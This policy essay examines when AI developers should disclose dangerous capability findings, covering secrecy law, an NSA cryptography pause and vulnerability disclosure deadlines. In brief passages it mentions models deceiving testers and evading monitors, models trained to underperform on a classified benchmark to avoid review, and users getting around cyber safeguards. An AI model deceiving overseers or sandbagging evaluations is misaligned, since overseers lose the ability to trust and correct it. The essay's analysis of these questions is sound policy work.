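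### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may hold the same finding, and any one of them can make it public. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show why this leads to too many announcements even if everyone means well. Suppose that an announcement would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a chance p of mistakenly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of N developers announces it is:

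1 − (1 − p)^N

A single announcement reveals the capability to everyone, so the outcome depends on the developer who is most optimistic about announcing it. In one example, each developer independently has about a 16% chance of making the announcement. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

The paper's remedy is for each party to become less willing to act alone. Before announcing a finding, developers could share their reasoning, give less weight to their own enthusiasm for announcing it, or ask whether most of the others who could announce it would want to. Sharing is awkward here because a developer may have to reveal the finding to discuss whether to reveal it.

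Joliot in 1939 looks like a perfect example, but he also worried that someone else would publish first. The model leaves out rivalry, so it probably understates how hard secrets are to keep.

It may also overstate the case for keeping them. The later version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concedes that history may not favour conformity. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies on this concession. The paper answers that conformity is a mistake only where a group is already too reluctant to act alone. AI companies may well be too reluctant when a finding is embarrassing. If five of them agree to keep quiet about their models' misbehaviour, that is poor evidence that silence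 is best for anyone else.

### "Someone else will find it soon"

Secrecy seems pointless if rivals are about to make the same discovery. People argued this in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that an attacker could do the same.

The leading companies have since matched each other quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and in July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent. In cybersecurity, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and by September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. These gaps suggest a lead of two to five months, though the companies used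 different tests and the dates are those of public announcements, not of when each company first had the capability.

These cases do not show how fast rivals would have moved without an announcement, because the Brown students knew from OpenAI that GPT-2 worked, and everyone at OpenAI could read about Mythos Preview. Discoveries that companies make separately, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's cryptographic findings, are better evidence.

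A rival's discovery of a capability also doesn't mean that attackers have it. Only the New York group was running an experiment similar to Joliot's, though Joliot's group assumed that physicists everywhere were looking for neutrons from fission. The New York group found them at almost the same time but was willing to keep quiet. OpenAI likewise limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Attackers catch up when they can steal a comparable model or run a published one without safeguards, which may be much later.

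Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore the objection. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to decide, because otherwise everyone can excuse publication by pointing to everyone else. That is a good principle for writing a shared policy, but it is less useful to a single company that cannot bind its rivals, since ignoring what those rivals are about to do could leave defenders unprepared.

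A short lead is also a reason against silence. Suppose that in the model attackers would succeed in month 5 even if the developer stayed silent, and in month 3 if it announced the capability. The announcement would be worthwhile if it gave defenders more than the two months it gave attackers. The developer should then use its brief lead to warn defenders.

### Four kinds of finding

An AI finding differs from the discovery of fission because the developer usually controls the model that has the capability. An attacker who learns that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability still has to build, steal or wait for a similar model. If the model is already on sale, the developer can often block the dangerous use before disclosing the finding.

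In biology, the concern is the third row of the table, because vaccines take a long time to develop and some may never work. There may also be many would-be attackers who lack ideas. But Anthropic has already said publicly that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so confirming this general capability again would teach attackers little. The developer has a much stronger case for refusing to answer narrow questions, such as whether its model has found a way around a particular vaccine. It must also refuse when the answer is no, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that the answer is yes.

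Most cyber findings belong in the second row. Attackers already know that software has flaws, and a warning that models have become good at finding them gives defenders a reason to patch faster. The exceptions, like the master keys, involve a weakness in something that millions of people use and nobody can replace quickly. Confirming that such a weakness exists could prompt capable attackers to search for it years before everyone has switched to something safer.

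For nuclear weapons, the general existence proof dates from 1945. Lewis and colleagues note that only large, state-like organisations could build one even with perfect knowledge, so a terrorist gains little from hearing that a model knows some nuclear physics. A yes about a cheaper way to enrich uranium would be another matter. Heisenberg never did his sum because he thought the uranium was unobtainable, and a government that has shelved a weapons programme for the same reason might reopen it. No patch exists for that. (Secrecy law may settle the question before the developer gets to weigh it.)

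Findings of misalignment, such as a model that deceives its testers, are the hardest to justify hiding. The model can behave this way whether or not the developer announces it, and an announcement would let other developers who are training similar models look for the same fault. A developer can withhold details of how a model evaded its monitors, because they might help another model or a person do the same. But apart from avoiding embarrassment, it has little reason to withhold the fact that the evasion happened.

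## When does government secrecy law decide for the developer?

The law may forbid a developer to disclose a finding, however the developer weighs the benefit to defenders against the benefit to attackers. In the United States, this seldom happens to a company that discovered something with its own staff and money. The main exceptions are information about nuclear weapons and secrets that the company has agreed to keep. Officials can also ask for a company's cooperation without a legal order. By the end of November 2026, three leading AI companies had paused a whole line of research at the NSA's request.

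### What the government may classify

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), or Executive Order 13526, sets the basic rules. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* describes it as the order that currently governs classification.

The President and Vice President can classify information, as can officials the President designates and people to whom those officials delegate the power in writing. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and infrastructure weaknesses that bear on national security. The official must reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to "identify or describe" the damage. An official who has significant doubt about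 the need for secrecy must not classify the information.

The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A developer that adopted the same rule could not stay silent for any of these reasons, which are the ones most likely to tempt it.

The ban is hard to enforce because an official with an improper motive can usually record a legitimate one, and judges defer heavily to agencies on national security. In 1953, long before this order, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died in it. Officials had warned that the report would reveal secret equipment. When the families obtained a copy about half a century later, it contained little about the equipment but recorded that the Air Force had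 failed to fit heat shields to the engines.

A developer's own results are normally outside this system because the government doesn't own or control them. If Anthropic's staff use Anthropic's computers to find a weakness in an encryption algorithm, an NSA official has no power under the order to classify the result, even if the official considers it as sensitive as anything in the agency's files.

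The same result could be classified if the company had found it while working for the NSA. If a contractor's work for an agency seems to need classification, the contractor must protect it and send it to the agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If Anthropic reported a weakness it had found on its own, the NSA could classify its own analysis of that weakness, but receiving a copy of the finding would not obviously give it control of the original.

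Government secrecy law probably explains Anthropic's silence about nuclear-risk tests of its models in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration assessed the models, so the government could decide whether to classify the assessments, even though Anthropic owned the models.

In 1950 Congress made it a crime for anyone, in or out of government, to publish classified information about American or foreign codes. The statute defines classified information as whatever an agency has specifically restricted for national security reasons, and does not explicitly require the government to own it. A prosecutor might try to use the statute against a company that published a codebreaking result over the NSA's objection. Such a case would be novel, and the company would have a strong free-speech defence.

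### Secret from the start

Nuclear information, by contrast, can be secret without an official marking it first, so lawyers call it "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, is Restricted Data unless the government has removed it from that category. Executive Order 13526 leaves this material to the Act, and the Energy Department's rules allow it to classify nuclear data that private people produce without a government contract.

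If a model being tested devises a workable new way to enrich uranium, its output may be Restricted Data as soon as it appears, even though no official has seen it and the testers have no security clearance. The company would need to ask the Energy Department what it may say. Announcing only that the model found a cheaper enrichment method would reveal that one exists, and that fact may itself be Restricted Data because it concerns the production of enriched uranium. The law could therefore forbid the company even to confirm that the finding exists.

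The best-known attempt to enforce the Act against a publisher is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, which asked the Energy Department to check the material for accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued in March.

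Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, although he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," and he ordered the magazine not to publish the article.

While the magazine appealed, a researcher helping the defence found reports containing sensitive weapons data on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

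So no appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can treat privately discovered nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists. The case also shows why going to court is a poor way to keep a secret. The Energy Department ordinarily tells people with access to nuclear secrets not to comment on whether published information is accurate. But to stop Morland, officials had to swear that his article contained Restricted Data, which confirmed to foreign weapons designers that he had got something important right.

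The government can also restrict private work through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it, and about 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The Act matters little for most dangerous capability findings, because the orders depend on a patent application and a developer can find that a model breaks a cipher without applying for one.

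### Cryptographers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on cryptography. Then academics began to publish methods good enough to worry the NSA, which had no clear power to stop them.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society he belonged to, warning that presenting cryptography papers at its meetings might break weapons export rules. The NSA later insisted that he had acted on his own. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the inventors of RSA, an encryption method that later became a standard for online commerce, put off mailing copies of their paper. Martin Hellman of Stanford went ahead with a talk that autumn, but presented his students' work himself because they had more to lose from a prosecution.

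The government tried secrecy orders next. In 1978 it imposed them on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device, and on a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then asked to talk with the universities. He wanted a law that would let the agency review cryptography papers before publication. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which included both Hellman and Davida, rejected compulsion but recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send the NSA their papers, and the agency would explain as far as it could why it wanted any changes. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but authors who remained unconvinced could still publish. Davida dissented, arguing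 that restraints would damage the research and that the NSA had not shown they were needed.

Some cryptographers sent in papers, and the NSA seldom objected. Others never took part, and the scheme faded as the field grew and became more international. The scheme did not stop other parts of the government from overreaching. In January 1987 the Army had a secrecy order imposed on three Israeli researchers who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. They had already presented the method at conferences, and the government withdrew the order within days, reportedly after the NSA stepped in.

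In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, after the NSA objected. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Xerox sold a great deal to the government and had little to gain from a quarrel over one paper. AI developers today have many more dealings with the government than Xerox did, so they are likely to take an official's request at least as seriously.

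These researchers were mostly inventing codes, and publishing a good code mainly makes spying harder. AI companies have been finding weaknesses in codes the public already uses, which could expose everyone's secrets at once. The NSA's poor record of predicting harm in the 1970s is therefore limited evidence that it is wrong today.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials.

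The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that the President could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

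The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It also warned that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part, and that participating developers might face more probing questions about their test results.

Some critics think developers have little real choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Later events give some reason to agree. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign staff. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the department's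 notice a "standardless export letter". According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, officials acted after learning that users could get around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic responded to the ban by cutting off all users. The department allowed selected partners to regain access on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

That letter restricted who could use the models but did not ban discussion of what they could do. Even so, a company that has lost its best product for two weeks will probably take an informal request from another department seriously.

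### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

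The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit it filed on 1 September, which also seeks the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis. The first response was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of it was blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

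At the end of October the government withheld another 30 records (60 pages) in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they included a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. This was not a Glomar response, because the government listed what it was withholding and cited the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations. The deliberations exemption is an odd fit for finished rules that outside companies are supposed to follow.

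The government has good reason to classify the benchmark. The tests may include realistic attacks, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. Hiding the rules for taking part is much harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they are under review.

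### May a developer say that its model is covered?

Nothing in the published order forbids a developer to tell a reporter whether the NSA's director has decided that its new model is covered. The order classifies the benchmarking process and lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it leaves open whether the decision itself is secret too. It also makes the government's access to a model subject to "nondisclosure requirements", but in context these seem meant to stop officials from leaking the company's secrets rather than to restrict what the company says.

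The unpublished framework may be stricter. Because the label is the government's own decision, an official could classify it, though he could not classify the company's test results. Employees with clearances would then have to keep the label secret. The company might also have signed an agreement not to reveal it, and American courts have enforced such agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agreed review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

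Outsiders can't tell whether a developer may say its model is covered, and the answer may depend on what each company has signed. A company that has signed nothing and did not learn of the label through a classified channel has no obvious legal reason to refuse to say.

A company that must keep a government designation secret can still discuss its own evidence. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold, and it could make the same kind of announcement about its next model, whatever the NSA called that model. The company could say that it never discusses government designations, then describe what its own tests found. It would have to give the same reply about designations even for its weakest models. An unexplained month between finishing a model and sharing it with partners might still reveal that the model had been designated.

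### The cryptography pause

The NSA considered going further that autumn, without any published order. Reuters reported on 6 December that the agency was weighing sweeping restrictions on the use of AI to study cryptography (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two unnamed sources said that people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result.

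The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The story came out just after the NSA and several companies warned publicly that some widely used cryptography was weaker than people had believed.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its proposals to be binding, which agency would enforce them, or how. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) calls the pause both a "request" and an "order". The companies could have refused a request, so complying with one was their choice, whereas an order should have an identifiable basis in law.

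The clearance proposal could turn a company's own research into classified information that the researchers who produced it cannot discuss or, in some cases, even read. A person who receives a clearance signs a lifelong agreement to protect classified information, and once the NSA has shown that person something secret, any later work that draws on it may be classified too. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared this outcome. Clearances normally go only to citizens, and the America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. If that estimate is even roughly right, the proposal would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

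### Should the state decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that codebreaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and who saw the results. He presented encryption as something of a special case, so he was not endorsing state control of every dangerous finding.

The argument behind this is serious. A developer knows what its model found, but the NSA also knows which government systems depend on the broken algorithm and may know whether a foreign service has found the same flaw. It can warn military networks over secure channels, and it can tell two companies that they have made the same discovery when neither would tell the other. The America First Policy Institute adds that companies use their newest models internally for months before release, so the most dangerous capabilities may exist where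 no official can see them. It wants the government to have access to these models, or at least regular reports about them. But access would not by itself require public silence, because a company can tell the NSA everything and still tell the public that a danger exists.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in a common algorithm endangers the communications it protects but helps it break into others. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can tell "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". A developer that gives the agency a first look should therefore want to know when the agency will allow the flaw to be fixed. The December warning suggests that the agency put protection first this time, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so again.

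Soghoian also objects that foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian's objection is stronger against stopping the research than against keeping its results quiet. An American company that kept working in secret could still help defenders prepare, while one that stopped would know less when a foreign laboratory caught up. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry heavyweights and independent experts think controls on the research would harm national security.

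The government's record of keeping too much secret is another reason for caution. The Obama White House presented Executive Order 13526 partly as an answer to "the problem of over-classification", and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act less than a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes a backlog of more than 400 million pages of classified records that were at least 25 years old. Some of those pages surely deserved protection, but officials tend to classify too much because they rarely suffer for it, while classifying too little risks a scandal. Erwin Griswold, who had argued for the government against publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of the harm the government predicted.

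For AI findings, this supports warning the NSA early but not giving it an unlimited veto. The agency's prediction of harm deserves weight for a few weeks or months, while defenders prepare. After that, the agency should have to identify or describe the damage, as Executive Order 13526 requires for the government's own secrets.

### A bar or a request

A developer that the law forbids to speak has an excuse that one honouring a request does not. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, partly because the law sometimes forbids a company to mention the demand itself. For example, the FBI can order a company to hand over certain customer records and forbid it to reveal that the order exists. Since 2015 the law has let companies publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in broad bands that begin at zero. A company that received none can therefore publish the same band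 as one that received two hundred, neither confirming nor denying that it received any.

No comparable secrecy rule is known to cover the cryptography pause. Unless an agreement or a classified instruction bound it, each company could decide for itself whether to say, when it paused, that it had stopped some research because the NSA had asked. The companies might have had good reasons to stay quiet, since attackers who learned that the NSA wanted codebreaking research stopped would have concluded that somebody had found something.

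Officials may urge a company to stay silent as forcefully as they like, but they may not threaten to punish it for lawful speech. The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator was accused of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. A threat is hard to prove, however, when the government buys the company's products and can restrict its exports, because officials don't need to mention either for the company to feel threatened.

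A developer that receives such a request should ask for it in writing, with the legal basis if there is one. It should find out whether the official wants to hide the method, the content or the existence of the finding, because an official worried about the method may not object to a short public warning. It should also agree on a date when the silence ends or the official has to make the case again. If a reporter then asks, the company can decline to discuss the subject, but it should not say the law prevents it from answering. If a hospital stays exposed because the company agreed to wait, the company and the official share responsibility.

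## How long may someone who finds a security flaw keep it quiet?

For decades, software companies have asked people who find flaws in their products to keep quiet, and the finders have learned to set a deadline in response. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a set time. Security researchers developed this practice largely among themselves, after much argument, to handle information that helps both attackers and defenders. An AI developer with a dangerous finding has a similar problem, but often has no one to report it to who could fix it.

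### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that an attacker can take over a phone with a specially made picture. She sends the vendor, the company that makes the software, a private report with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the attack. The engineers confirm the flaw and start on a fix. If the vendor doesn't reply, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to take the case (it turns down some valid ones for lack of time) and contacts the vendor. The vendor or the centre then gives the flaw a public reference number. Before the announcement is published, CERT/CC shows a draft to the researcher, the vendor and other companies that build the vendor's code into their own products.

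A deadline stops the vendor from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, which is shorter if attackers are already using the flaw and longer if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC won't simply wait for the fix because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible publication coming often feel they have to publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

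Project Zero, Google's security research team, allows 90 days for a fix before it publishes a flaw. It used to wait up to 30 more days for users to install the fix, but it ended that extension on 13 November and announced that shorter deadlines would follow (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Three days later, Anthropic cut the time it allows for flaws that its models find (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

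| Who sets the deadline | December 2026 | Already announced |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No change |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, 30 days if high or critical severity, otherwise 45 |

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws, while Silvanovich, of Google's Project Zero, ignores severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. She is right about the likelihood, but a severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it, so there is still a reason to fix it sooner. Her better argument is that Project Zero can't negotiate over each flaw now that it finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

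They also disagree about what to do once a fix is out. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a delay of about 30 days before full details are published, so that users have time to update. Silvanovich thinks such a delay creates a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

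In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that the team would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. This is the opposite of neither confirming nor denying, because it makes the existence of the finding public while keeping its content and method secret.

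The team wanted to help companies that depend on someone else's code. A phone maker may not hear for months that its chip supplier has a fix ready, and a public notice prompts it to ask. Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". Google Project Zero (2019) had already argued in its FAQ that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker gains nothing useful from hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media server.

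In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that notices that don't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The trial's public list gives some support to both sides. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* showed 44 flaws still within their deadlines, 33 of them Apple's. It also showed six that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google would probably not want to publish those five if it were using the list to embarrass its rivals.

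An attacker can learn more from the list than from any single notice. On 25 August 2026 Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image-decoding software, and anyone with a capable model could infer from that where to search. Attackers have long known that image software is a good target, so the extra danger is probably small. The notices are safe mainly because they report the kind of flaw attackers already expect, unlike news of an unexpected AI capability.

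### Do deadlines work?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to study how publishing a flaw affects vendors. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. This finding covers what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to get much of the same effect earlier by threatening to publish.

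Google Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose when flaws would be disclosed for more than a decade before adopting disclosure deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline policy, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time as of July 2025. The comparison has no control group, and the team admits that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. A deadline therefore gets a particular flaw fixed sooner, but part of the gain may come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

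The other argument for deadlines is that someone else may find the flaw while the vendor is working on it. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of about 200 exploits (working attacks based on flaws that the vendors didn't know about) and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

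RAND studied flaws that skilled attackers had chosen to keep, while Herr and colleagues studied products in which thousands of people were looking for flaws to earn rewards. Neither team could count a flaw that two attackers had both found and kept secret, so the true rates of rediscovery were probably higher.

### What AI has changed

Several people who handle reports think that AI has sharply increased the rate at which flaws are rediscovered. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the agreed period of silence. Anthropic also reports more rediscovery as models improve. Neither gives a figure comparable with those of 2017, so it is much clearer that the rate has risen than by how much.

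A higher rate of independent discovery calls for a shorter deadline. As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of independently finding a flaw within 90 days, and the risk is the same every day. His chance of finding it within 30 days is then 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. If the 90-day chance were only 5%, cutting the deadline to 30 days would reduce it to just under 2%, which might not justify the trouble for vendors.

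Shortening the deadline could cause considerable trouble. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that Google Project Zero listed as closed on 3 November, vendors had dealt with 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. They were working to a 90-day deadline and might have gone faster under a shorter one. But vendors told Silvanovich that they may stop trying if they can't meet a deadline, so she is shortening it in stages.

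According to The Decoder, security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day deadline assumed attackers would need days or weeks to turn a published fix into an attack, and that models can now do it in minutes. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) replies that AI's speed should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Both can be right, since an unpaid maintainer of a popular program still has to read the report.

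Word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, leaked before the embargo ended. Researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, The Next Web reported. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation, SC Media UK reported. The leak gave attackers a hint, but it also gave some large sites time to protect themselves.

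### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By late May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, about 6%. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. Some maintainers need more time, and some fixes may go uncounted, but Anthropic said in May that because finding flaws had become easy, the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and repair them.

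The deadline starts only when the finder sends the report, so a finder who is slow to send it can stay silent much longer than the policy suggests. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the ledger's findings as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after this check. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports without the same outside check. It says it lacks the capacity to report the rest sooner. The security company VulnCheck expects other researchers to find many of the same flaws during the wait, and worries that attackers will too.

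Anthropic also disclosed in November that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension may be kind to overworked volunteers, but a deadline that the finder often extends puts little pressure on maintainers.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

The ledger contains 7,349 entries. For a flaw that Anthropic has not yet reported, the public sees only a date and a hash, which is a string of letters and digits computed from a document. Anthropic uses a function called SHA-3-512, which turns a document of any length into a 128-character hash. Changing one comma in the document changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same one.

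A company can seal a report by publishing its hash. When it later publishes the report, anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that the company had written exactly that report by the time it published the hash, but not that the report is true or important.

Anthropic uses the method for flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models, and reveals details in stages. It adds the severity ratings after telling the maintainer, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes. The hash of a withdrawn entry stays on the list, so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes. The dates are less reliable, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date on which it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders therefore need a saved copy of the page to prove the timing.

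A developer could also seal its answer about a dangerous capability by publishing a hash of it. It would have to add a long random number to the answer before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could compute the hashes of "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. If it published one sealed answer to the same question for every model, including the harmless ones, publishing a hash would reveal nothing about the result. The developer could then refuse to confirm or deny the finding, but it couldn't change its answer later. It must not publish two sealed answers to the same question about one model, or it could open whichever looked better.

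A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a claim is true without revealing why. For example, you could prove to a friend who can't tell red from green that he is holding one ball of each colour. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks you whether he did. If the balls looked identical to you, you would have only a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. When you do, he knows that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Computer scientists have built such proofs for any claim that a program can check.

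In March 2026, Google Quantum AI published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, in which Babbush and colleagues announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography protecting Bitcoin with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That was about a twentieth of earlier estimates. They withheld the quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that they had working circuits of the stated size without revealing them. About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* how it had exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a proof of an even better result. Google repaired the program and its scientific claim stood, but the forgery showed that such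 a proof is reliable only if the software that checks it is.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit codebreaking and software attacks, where a program can test whether the attack works. No program can check that a model would help a novice grow a virus. A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't help a developer that wants to hide whether it has a finding, because publishing the proof confirms that the finding exists.

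### Flaws that the government keeps

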